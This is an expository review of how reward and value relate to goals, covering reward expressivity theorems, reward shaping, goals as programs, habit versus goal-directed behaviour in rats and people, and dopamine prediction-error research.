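This takes very little memory. If we count the last lever as part of the present state, along with the lamp, the reward is Markov again. A reward machine is a simple device that switches between a few internal states as events happen and gives reward according to its current state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a proof that reward machines can express a ranking of this kind that Markov rewards cannot.

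Another remedy is to use more than one reward. Suppose one reward counts left presses and another counts right presses, both discounted at 0.9. LR scores about 5.3 for left and 4.7 for right, RL scores the reverse, and LL scores 10 and 0. Requiring at least 4 on both rewards accepts LR and RL and rejects LL and RR. Bowling and colleagues cite Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) for the general result that several Markov rewards together can express strictly more than a single Markov reward can.

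### The five axioms

Bowling and colleagues asked exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. Like Amir and colleagues in later work, they treated a goal as a preference between experience distributions, i.e. a ranking of uncertain prospects. They required the ranking to satisfy five axioms, the first four of which come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

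| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. | Serve justice and happiness, which have no common measure. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | Prefer an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple. |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, never changes their order. | Make as many trips as possible within a limit on average risk. |
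| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | Put safety first, and consider speed only to break ties. |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | Putting the same step before two prospects multiplies the difference between them by a factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step. | Press a different lever for each lamp. |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies the first four axioms exactly when some *utility function* $u$ gives each experience a number so that the better prospect always has the higher average utility. This is enough to define a reward that depends on history. After history $h$, let the reward for the next step $t$ be the utility it adds, $u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h\cdot t$ is the history with $t$ at the end. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole experience. But computing them may require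 a complete memory of the past, which no real agent has. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is a recent attempt to deal with this problem. It starts from preferences that depend on the full history, gives axioms under which value can still be computed one period at a time, and uses the result to replace the history with a smaller state.

The fifth axiom makes memory unnecessary. In terms of utility, it is

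$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

where $t\cdot A$ is prospect $A$ with step $t$ in front. If $B$ is the empty experience, with a utility of 0, then $t\cdot B$ is just the step $t$. Writing $r(t)$ for the utility of that step alone and $h$ for any experience that may follow, we get

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

which has the same form as the equation for the return, except that the discount can differ from step to step. Conversely, anyone who starts from this equation can recover the axiom by subtraction. So the five axioms hold exactly when some Markov reward and some discount function, which may vary in this way, reproduce the ranking. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so the remaining disagreement is about the axioms and about whether goals are preferences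 of this kind.

The monkey's goal breaks the fifth axiom. The monkey should prefer right at green after pressing left at red, and left at green after pressing right at red. But the factor $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, so an earlier step can shrink or remove the difference between two prospects, not reverse it.

Abel and colleagues describe another inexpressible task, in which Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches. Bowling and colleagues do not count this as a goal, because both policies lead to exactly the same experience. Their definition seems right for goals about what happens, but it also excludes some perfectly sensible instructions, such as Skalse and Abate's example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Two journeys may be identical in everything the traveller sees and does, even though the way back was open on one and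 blocked on the other. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, because they depend on what the agent could have done, and prove that a Markov reward typically cannot express them.

### Incomparable values, limits and risk

Few people would defend cyclic preferences among apples, bananas and chocolate, but the other axioms exclude goals that are harder to dismiss. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) takes its case against completeness from the philosopher Ruth Chang. There may be no common scale for comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with a breakfast. Someone who found the walk and the breakfast equally good would prefer a slightly better breakfast to the walk, but someone who can't compare them may still be unable to choose. An agent has to do something, but its choice may reveal very little about how it ranks the options, because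 it may pick arbitrarily. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that there are versions of utility theory without completeness.

The usual reply to the problem of multiple objectives is that the agent can add them with suitable weights. Bowling and colleagues discuss a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If a minute saved is always worth the same amount of energy, a weighted sum captures the trade-off. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards can too.

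A limit on one quantity cannot be replaced by a weight on it. Suppose the taxi company wants as many trips as possible but allows at most one near miss a day on average. Driving style A gives 2 trips a day and no near misses, and style B gives 4 trips and 2 near misses, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the taxi in the garage on half of all days. A then averages 1 trip and no near misses, while B averages 2 trips and 1 near miss, which is allowed. B is now better, so the goal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues find the same reversal in another small example and conclude that such objectives do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes.

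Giving safety absolute priority violates continuity instead, because no gain in speed could make up for even a tiny extra chance of a crash. Defenders of reward have a better answer here, because hardly anyone wants safety to have absolute priority. People who take a taxi to save ten minutes, for example, accept a small risk for the sake of speed.

Attitudes to risk come in two kinds, which break different axioms. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability, although the gamble earns 5.5 on average. One possible reason is that each extra unit matters less than the one before. If $n$ drops of juice are worth $\sqrt{n}$, then 5 certain drops are worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66. This goal has a utility function, so it satisfies the first four axioms. It breaks the fifth because the worth of a drop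 depends on how many came before it. The first is worth 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. A reward that depends on the number of drops so far can express the goal.

According to Skalse and Abate, no Markov reward can express risk aversion of this sort. But they assume a fixed discount factor, and Bowling and colleagues' variable discount allows an exception. If every drop is worth exactly half as much as the one before, we can give a reward of 1 per drop and apply a discount of 0.5 only when a drop arrives. The monkey then avoids gambles and needs no memory. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward signal can represent risk-averse utilities. This is also consistent with Skalse and Abate's result, because in Silver and colleagues' framework the reward comes from the environment and can depend on the whole history.

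The other sort of risk aversion is a special liking for certainty. The economist Maurice Allais illustrated it with two choices. The first is between a million dollars for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the sure million. The second is between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million, with nothing otherwise, and many of the same people now choose the chance of five million. The only difference is that an 89% chance of a million, which both options in the first choice included, has become an 89% chance of nothing. By independence, changing a part that both options share should not affect which one people prefer. No utility function fits this pattern, so it can't be expressed as a reward for what happens, even with perfect memory.

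Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of this kind by distinguishing having a goal from pursuing it well. Their theorem concerns goals that can be expressed rationally, and people may choose badly when pursuing them. That is a good answer for anyone who would change one of the two choices after seeing the argument. But some people would stand by both, and they seem to have a goal that breaks the axiom. Defining goals to exclude theirs would save the reward hypothesis, but the hypothesis would then cover less.

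### The form and meaning of a goal

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow a distinction from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but report the same event. In the same way, they argue, reward is a form in which a goal can be written, and its meaning is a ranking of policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. If Alice doubles every reward, Bob's values all double and the ranking of his policies is unchanged. The results about expressibility then concern how many meanings a particular form can convey. (Abel and Ho's informal restatement of the 2021 theorem is too strong. They say that every finite environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses, but in an environment with a single state, Alice can always give 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.)

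Changing the form of a goal can make it easier to pursue. Abel and Ho imagine someone who wants to run the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also tries to beat the previous day's time. Suppose the runner gets an extra reward of 1 for every minute gained since the day before. The runner could then alternate between running five minutes slower and five minutes faster, earning 5 every two days indefinitely without getting any closer to the four-hour goal. Subtracting 1 for every minute lost fixes this, because alternating then earns nothing overall.

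*Potential-based shaping*, which the computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is the general form of this cure. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher the closer the state seems to success. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, the potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so it cancels. With $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials, the extra rewards of an endless run add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This amount is the same for every policy from that start, so the runner's daily encouragement doesn't change the order of the policies or the meaning of the goal.

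Some forms of goals are also easier to combine than others. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that can pass either a small blue piece of cheese or a small pink one on its way to a big piece. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the big piece and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals before planning a route. A good form for goals would therefore have parts that an agent can easily recombine.

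### Goals as programs

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) suggests that computer programs have this property. Each program takes a record of what the agent did and produces a score. For a throwing game, it might check that the player held a ball while standing on the rug, that the ball was then in the air, and that it came to rest in the bin, and add a point for each success. Replacing "bin" with "desk" gives a new game. Such a program has to keep track of earlier events, so its reward depends on history, and it works much like a reward machine.

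To collect goals, Davidson and colleagues put people in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a one-player game with a scoring system. They contacted 192 people, 114 of whom finished, and translated the 98 usable games into programs by hand. The games shared many parts. Ignoring which objects were involved, Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, though half of the structures appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about objects. They threw balls and stacked blocks, a few threw blocks, and nobody tried to stack balls.

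Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates new games. It learned to tell the real programs from damaged copies, using 89 features, and searched for programs that scored well by this standard. A second group of 100 people, who did not know where each game came from, gave 892 ratings of real and generated games on seven five-point scales. Generated games with the same broad features as some real game scored about the same as the real ones on all seven scales. Generated games of kinds that no participant had invented scored 1.4 points lower than real games on human-likeness and 1.0 lower on how fun they were to play.

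The similar scores do not show that the first kind of generated game is as good as the real ones. The estimated gap in human-likeness was 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.27, so a true gap of half a point is quite possible, and the raters did not agree very well. The experiment is also limited evidence about goals in general, because Davidson and colleagues asked for games with scores and left out those that needed too much interpretation. Nearly everything that remained was bound to fit a program that produces a score. They admit they don't know how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

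A successful translation also doesn't show that the players had such programs in their heads, just as describing a goal as a reward doesn't show that the agent represents it as one. If an onlooker assigns 1 to whatever an agent with a fixed policy does and 0 to everything else, the agent counts as maximising reward, even if it is a thermostat. (Latent Goal Analysis has the opposite problem, since it can find a target in a reward whether or not the agent has one.) Bowling and colleagues' theorem sets a stricter condition, because the reward must reproduce a whole ranking, but it guarantees only that a suitable reward function exists. A runner could represent the goal of finishing in four hours as a sentence, an image of the clock at the finishing line or a number for each state, and the same function would exist in every case.

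To find out which form a mind uses, researchers need evidence beyond the ranking of policies, such as which plans come easily. Abel and Ho give the example of a person who wants to eat out less. The goal of cooking more at home ranks behaviour in almost the same way, but it makes it easier to start planning, because the person can think of one dish to cook instead of all the restaurants to avoid.

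## How does expected future reward turn means into ends?

Abel and Ho's marathon runner needed an extra reward for daily progress because the finish was far away. An agent that learns values does not need one, because the steps towards a reward acquire value themselves. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) gives the example of a customer ordering ice cream, who may care about the order only as long as it leads to ice cream. It is less obvious whether an agent can also come to want such a step for its own sake.

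### How value spreads backwards

Suppose the thirsty monkey now sees a lamp light, then hears a tone, then hears a valve click, and then gets its juice, which counts as a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the monkey corrects each signal's value by the temporal-difference rule as soon as the next event arrives.

| Trials completed | Value of lamp | Value of tone | Value of click |
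|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Very many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first trial only the click gains value, because the juice comes straight after it. On the second trial the tone gains value too, because the click that follows it is now worth 0.5, even though juice has never come straight after the tone. The lamp first gains value on the third trial, once the tone has value.

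As in the corridor, value falls with distance from the reward. A signal ten steps before the click would be worth 0.35, and one 22 steps before it less than 0.1. If we offered the monkey an immediate drink worth 0.85 in place of the rest of the sequence, it should accept when the lamp lights (0.81) and refuse when the tone sounds (0.9).

### Stored and planned values

The values in the table are *stored*. The monkey has a number for the lamp, but the number contains no information about juice. An agent can also use planning to work out a value when it needs one. According to *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026), a planner must know what each action leads to and how desirable each outcome is. If opening the fridge leads to chocolate with probability 0.9, and chocolate is worth 10, then opening the fridge is worth 9.

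The difference matters when something changes. Suppose the monkey learns, away from the apparatus, that the juice has gone bad and is now worth 0. A planner can lower the values of the lamp, tone and click immediately. Stored values change only with further trials, and the correction spreads backwards as slowly as the original values did. The lamp's value is still 0.81 after two trials with bad juice, and falls only to 0.71 after the third.

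But planning takes a lot of computation. With three options at every step, there are 59,049 possible ten-step plans. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the brain has one system that plans and another that uses stored values, and relies on whichever is likely to be more accurate at the time. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* models an agent that combines the two, planning along the most promising branches and using stored values wherever it stops searching.

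### Spoiling the food

A rat that presses a lever for food looks the same whether it relies on stored values or on planning. The lever-and-chain experiment that Mannella and colleagues describe is one way to tell the difference, and Adams and Dickinson (1981) used another in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, and also gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. Next they gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. (The usual method is to pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill.) Finally, they tested the rats with a lever that produced nothing. In both of their experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

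A general loss of appetite can't explain this, because the control rats had an aversion of similar strength. The test also had to exclude food. If bad food had followed each press, prediction errors would have lowered the stored value of pressing, and even a rat that didn't know what the lever was for would have slowed down. Because there was no food in the test, the drop in pressing shows that the rats knew what the lever was for.

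This is why psychologists use devaluation as a test for goals. A rat that presses a lever to get food should press less once it no longer wants the food. A *habit* is a response that the situation triggers without any representation of the outcome, so if the rat presses out of habit, spoiling the food should not change how much it presses until it has pressed and experienced the bad food that results.

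After long training, rats often fail the devaluation test and keep pressing the lever for food they would refuse if it were offered to them. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to produce a habit when the lever works throughout the session. But when the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, Bouton's rats still passed the test after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* likewise reports that rats trained to press for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions.

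Other factors therefore matter more than the amount of training. Dickinson suggested that habits form when the animal stops experiencing a connection between how much it presses and how much reward it gets, which happens once it presses at a steady rate. Bouton thinks the predictability of the reward matters most. In his experiments, rats formed a habit if every tone brought food but remained goal-directed if only half of the tones did, even with the same number of rewarded presses. He proposes that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the result is certain.

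Bouton also found that habits are reversible. Rats that had formed one became sensitive to devaluation again after he unexpectedly changed their food or moved them to a different box. Evidently the rats still knew that the lever produces food, and the habit had only suppressed that knowledge.

The evidence from people is weaker. An early study found that three days of training made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day did, but three later studies failed to replicate it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, trained 107 students to press keys for money and then announced that one of the outcomes would now cost them money. Students with one and three days of training cut back by similar amounts. Those who cut back least also tended to rate the costly outcome as more pleasant, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood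 the change and were still pursuing a goal. (Habits may show up better in other tasks, since *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports an effect of longer training in people.)

A similar problem arises with rats. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that rats trained to press a lever while hungry pressed just as much when they were no longer hungry, unless they had tasted the food in that state. Rats that hadn't tasted it may still have been pursuing the food as a goal, without having learned that it was now worth less to them. So pressing just as much is only weak evidence of a habit, though a drop in pressing is good evidence of a goal.

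### Can a means become an end?

Rigoli uses "innate incentives" for outcomes that evolution has made attractive or aversive, such as food, water and pain. He asks whether learning can add *acquired incentives*, which an animal wants or avoids for their own sake. Rats will press a lever that only turns on a light that used to come before food. But they may do so because they expect food, in which case the light is still only a means.

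Parkinson and colleagues (2005) applied the devaluation test to a light that signaled sugar solution. They repeatedly showed rats the light followed by the solution, then gave the rats an aversion to the solution, and finally let them press a lever that only turned on the light. The rats still pressed it. Rigoli takes this as proof that the light had become valuable in itself. In his account, the light first acquires a stored value, which then enters the reward function the rat uses for planning.

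The experiment shows that a cue can keep motivating an animal after the reward it predicted has lost its value. It doesn't show that the light has become an end in the same sense as food, because a rat that planned only as far as the light and then relied on a stored value would press just as much. Other evidence suggests that a cue's power to motivate depends on what follows it, since animals gradually stop working for a cue if food no longer comes with it. Rigoli replies that in other experiments, responses lost in this way often return when the animal is moved to a new place, so the value may not be gone. He acknowledges that this hasn't yet been established for cues that animals work to obtain.

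Cues that predict food less directly may depend less on the food's value. In a 1980 experiment by Robert Rescorla, rats learned that a light came before food and then that a tone came before the light. After he devalued the food, the rats stopped reacting to the light but still reacted to the tone. This would be expected if the light had reminded the rats of food and the tone had only a stored value. But Rescorla measured reactions such as those an animal makes when it expects food, and nobody has tested whether rats would work to hear the tone.

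Rigoli proposes that people may also adopt an end simply because they see others pursue it. In the study he finds most convincing, children aged three to five received plastic discs for correct answers, but the discs did not affect their performance. After the children watched other children receive discs, the discs did improve their performance, although nobody had exchanged a disc for anything. Rigoli concludes that the children now wanted the discs for their own sake. The children may instead have learned that adults give discs as a mark of approval, which would make the discs a means rather than an end. Rigoli raises the same possibility about goals that people adopt when instructed to.

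Even if acquired incentives exist, it is not obvious why animals evolved to have them rather than treating the light as a mere means. Rigoli argues that wanting the means saves planning. Money leads to food, shelter and much else in most situations, so a person who wants money for its own sake does not have to work out each time what it will be for. This saves the most planning when the means reliably leads to the end.

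### Values in the choice of options

A means can also outlast its end in how a person frames a decision. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up following Jewish religious law, including the separation of meat and dairy, and later became an atheist. She no longer believes in the rule, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly holds her old values, which lie in how she divides up her options rather than in the reward she attaches to each.

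The obvious objection is that such divisions merely reflect an agent's rewards. Aronowitz agrees that this can be true of an artificial agent. An engineer who builds a robot to get through hedge mazes can score each simplified map $c$ by

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the robot would do with the best plan based on that map, $C(c)$ is the cost of using the map, and VOR stands for "value of representation". The best map would show the paths and ignore the height of the hedges, which a hedge-trimming robot would need. One could guess from the map what the robot is for, but only because the engineer derived the map from the reward.

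People's divisions have other sources. French speakers who watch a film of somebody walking tend to mark a new event when the person changes direction, but German speakers do not, probably because French tends to use a new verb at that point. Memories also change slowly when values change. Aronowitz counts these divisions as part of what a person values because they contain information about what the person cares about but do not come from the person's present rewards.

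This evidence supports the claim about sources better than the claim about values. French speakers don't care more than Germans about people turning corners. Aronowitz also knows of no experiments on whether past values survive as Masha's do. Masha's question about meat and dairy could be a habit of thought, like a rat's lever pressing after long training.

Aronowitz's view has different practical implications from the view that only reward counts. Zaid, who has never cared about birds, picks up from his brother the habit of sorting options by their effect on birds. According to Aronowitz, this habit gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds. If only reward counts, he has just adopted an unsuitable way of dividing up his options. Aronowitz is unsure whether her verdict is intuitive. It is easier to agree that how people divide up their options affects what they achieve. Hamza cares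 about birds and knows that windows with a visible coating are safer for them, but when he buys windows he compares only single and double panes, so his reward can't lead him to choose coated ones.

### Rewarding the means

An agent's reward can cause harm if its designer mistakes a means for an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study reward functions that mix a person's terminal goals, which are wanted for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which are wanted only as means.

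Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. In the waiting state, the reward is 0 and the agent has only a small chance of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can either stay or move on to a prize. After the prize, it returns to the waiting state. They score the agent by its average reward per step, without discounting.

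Let the prize be 20 and the wait 15 steps on average. An agent that always moves on collects −1 and 20 in every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. One that stays in the intermediate state gets −1 per step forever, the worst average possible. But the intermediate state has a high value, because the prize is only one step away. (Without discounting, value means how much more than the average the agent can expect to collect from there on.) The last column shows a reward function made up of 87% true reward and 13% value:

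| State | True reward | Value, with waiting as 0 | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 | 1.31 |
| Prize | 20 | 18.9 | 19.9 |

Under the mixed reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 1.31 per step and moving on earns 1.24. An agent that maximises the mixed reward therefore stays, and its average true reward falls from 1.12 to −1. With a prize of 1,000 and an average wait of 1,000 steps, mixing in 0.3% of value has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the share of value, the agent gets stuck if the prize is large enough and the chance of leaving the waiting state is small enough.

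The confusion is damaging in this environment because the agent can't visit the highly rewarding state often, but can spend as much time as it likes in another state with a high value and a low reward. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it rewards the change in potential from one state to the next, so an agent gains nothing by staying put. The mixed reward, by contrast, gives the agent the state's value again at every step.

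Such mixtures can arise when a machine learns rewards from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but care about her health. A common method is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assume that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also consider where each clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that if every clip is a single step, both clips in a pair start from the same state, and there are enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward is the value plus a constant. In their example with a 15-step wait, this learned reward traps the agent for any prize above about 1.08.

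Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could complete the level only once but remain on the ladder indefinitely. But the theorem about small mixtures covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that learned rewards in practice are exact blends of reward and value.

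An agent with the true reward would not stay stuck in the intermediate state because it overestimated the chance of getting the prize. Each step there would produce a negative prediction error, lowering the value of staying until the agent moved on. In much the same way, a light that a rat associates with food becomes less attractive when the food stops coming. But once the value is part of the reward function, the agent receives the reward it expects for staying, so there is no prediction error to correct the value.

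## What do dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal?

An agent that overrates a step towards a reward learns this from prediction errors. Many neuroscientists think the brain computes these errors and that dopamine neurons in the midbrain transmit them to the areas where learning happens. This would give a physical basis to the idea that goals rest on reward and value. However, a prediction error is different from a value, and these neurons also respond to events unrelated to reward.

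### Where the neurons are

Most of the brain's dopamine neurons lie in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, a short section at the top of the brainstem. The *ventral tegmental area* is near the midline, and the *substantia nigra* is on either side of it. Both send long fibres forward to the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain that helps select actions. Fibres from the ventral tegmental area run mainly to the lower part of the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and also to the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. Those from the substantia nigra run mainly to the upper part of the striatum. People with Parkinson's disease lose many of the dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra and have trouble starting movements.

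The search for a reward circuit goes back to 1954. *From Reward to Anhedonia* recounts how experimenters put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats turn on a weak current by pressing a lever. The rats pressed up to 2,000 times an hour until they were exhausted, and they came to prefer the current to food. The main dopamine pathway in this circuit runs from the ventral tegmental area to the striatum. Recordings from single neurons suggested that dopamine signals something other than reward itself, the $r$ in the equations, despite its place in this circuit.

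### From the juice to the cue

In the 1980s and 1990s, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. As a monkey learned that a cue came before juice, the neurons' response moved from the juice to the cue. If the juice then didn't come, the neurons' firing dipped when it was due. In 1997 Schultz and two theorists, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, pointed out that the temporal-difference error behaves the same way.

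The match was striking, but it held for only 55 to 80% of the neurons recorded, according to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026). Other laboratories have since found the pattern in several species and with several recording methods. *Dynamic Encoding of Reward Prediction Error Signals* (2026) reports initial evidence from pigeons that the response moves from reward to cue as the birds learn.

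Dopamine neurons signal good surprises better than bad ones. At rest they fire only a few times a second, so their firing rate can rise much further than it can fall. In *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019) identified 27 dopamine neurons in rats, which fired 7.7 times a second on average. These neurons paused when a reward did not come, but the pause depended little, if at all, on how strongly the rat had expected it.

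### Where the values are

Once the monkey fully expects its juice, the juice produces an error of about 0 even though it is still valuable, so the dopamine response does not measure the juice's value. The response to the tone is the difference $\gamma V(\text{tone}) - V(\text{silence})$, which is close to the tone's value only if the silence before it has a value near 0.

So the brain must hold the values somewhere else. A common proposal is that it stores them in the connections from the cortex to the striatum. Cortical neurons that respond to the tone excite neurons in the striatum, and the strength of the striatal response represents the tone's value. Dopamine then strengthens the connections that were just active after a positive error and weakens them after a negative one.

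### Switching the neurons on and off

A signal can resemble an error without contributing to learning. To test whether it contributes, researchers use *optogenetics*, in which they give selected neurons a light-sensitive protein and then switch them on or off with a laser.

One test uses an effect called *blocking*. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then presents a light together with the tone, followed by the same food. The rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. If dopamine signals prediction errors, triggering a burst of dopamine when the food arrives should make the rat learn about the light. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues found that it does. Other experiments have shown that briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons mimics a negative error.

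These experiments show that dopamine can cause learning, but they don't show what the animal learns. The light might gain a stored value, or the rat might learn that food follows the light. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments that separate the two possibilities. The experimenters stimulated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events go together, with or without reward. The rats linked the cues to whatever came next, which was sometimes food and sometimes another cue without value, but the cues did not gain value themselves. At least in these cases, the dopamine seems to have strengthened the link that the rat was forming.

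### A circuit that takes differences

To compute a temporal-difference error, a circuit must compare the value now with the value a moment ago. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for this comparison in mice. On each trial, a mouse smelled one of two odours. After one odour, on 75% of trials, a laser pulse released about as much dopamine in the nucleus accumbens as a drop of water would. Nothing followed the other odour. The mice got no water on these trials, so anything they learned about the odours had to come from the dopamine.

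Over many days, the odour itself began to trigger dopamine. When Campbell and colleagues left out the pulse, dopamine dipped at the time the pulse was due. Both effects were only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water. Meanwhile, neurons in the accumbens that carry the D1 type of dopamine receptor behaved as a value signal should. They responded more and more strongly to the odour and stayed active through the wait, but did not respond to the dopamine pulse.

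Next, they stimulated the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and fell when it ended, so the path from these neurons to the dopamine neurons was measuring change. It did not measure change alone, however. If value stays at a constant level $V$ and there is no reward, the temporal-difference error is

$$\delta = \gamma V - V = -(1-\gamma)V$$

This would be 0 without discounting, but discounting makes it negative, and more so for a larger $V$. During long, steady stimulation, dopamine did settle below its normal level, and stronger stimulation pushed it lower.

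Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second from these responses. Another group found a similar factor, 0.56, in mice waiting for rewards, though a third group found about 0.9. At 0.53, a reward ten seconds away would be worth less than 0.2% of the same reward now. Animals readily work for rewards further away than that, so this circuit can't explain all of their patience.

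The circuit also matters for real rewards. When Campbell and colleagues silenced this part of the accumbens in trained mice, expected water triggered far more dopamine and the odour that predicted it triggered less, as if the mice no longer expected the water. Dopamine responses to unexpected water and new odours did not change. This is good evidence that part of the striatum supplies a value and that the pathway to the dopamine neurons turns it into a prediction error, although natural behaviour probably involves other circuits too.

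### Wanting, liking and effort

According to the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, dopamine produces *wanting*, which they distinguish from *liking*, the pleasure of having something. They call the pull that dopamine gives to a cue or an object *incentive salience*. In their best-known experiment, they destroyed nearly all the dopamine fibres in the striatum of rats. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without a feeding tube. But when sugar water ran into their mouths, they licked their lips as healthy rats do.

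This result is compatible with the prediction-error theory, which does not equate dopamine with pleasure. The two theories differ on when dopamine affects behavior. If dopamine only drives learning, a burst at the cue can change what the animal does on later trials but not on the present one. If dopamine produces wanting, the burst should affect behavior immediately.

Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, reanalysed several experiments in which mice licked a spout while waiting for water. On trials where an odour triggered more dopamine, the mice licked more before the water came, even on the last day of training, when they had little left to learn. They also tended to lick more just after spontaneous peaks of dopamine between trials. Changes in alertness might explain these correlations. But in one experiment,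 the researchers had inhibited dopamine neurons during the cue on a random half of the trials, and the mice licked less on those trials, which neither alertness nor slow learning can explain.

Still, dopamine doesn't make an animal want just anything. Stimulating dopamine neurons during a cue that predicts nothing does not make mice lick. Pan reports that stimulation at the time of reward can keep animals seeking it, but that stimulation in place of a cue does not make them start. Hennig and colleagues can explain this with a model in which the prediction error both drives learning and directly drives licking, because the error at a worthless cue stays small even with some stimulation added. Dopamine also seems to matter more for some parts of reward seeking than for others. Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but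 not reward retrieval*, found that rats need mesolimbic dopamine pathways when a cue spurs them to seek a reward, but not when they go to collect it.

A related proposal is that dopamine tracks how worthwhile it is to make an effort. Mohebi and colleagues let rats choose between two holes, each of which delivered sugar pellets with a probability that changed from time to time. After a run of successes, the rats started the next trial sooner. Dopamine release in the core of the accumbens rose with their recent success, and also as they approached the place where they expected a reward. The firing of the dopamine neurons showed neither pattern, although it did include bursts that resembled positive prediction errors. Mohebi and colleagues conclude that bursts of firing serve learning, while local processes in the accumbens adjust release to motivate the animal. They can't rule out that neurons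 they didn't record from caused the changes in release.

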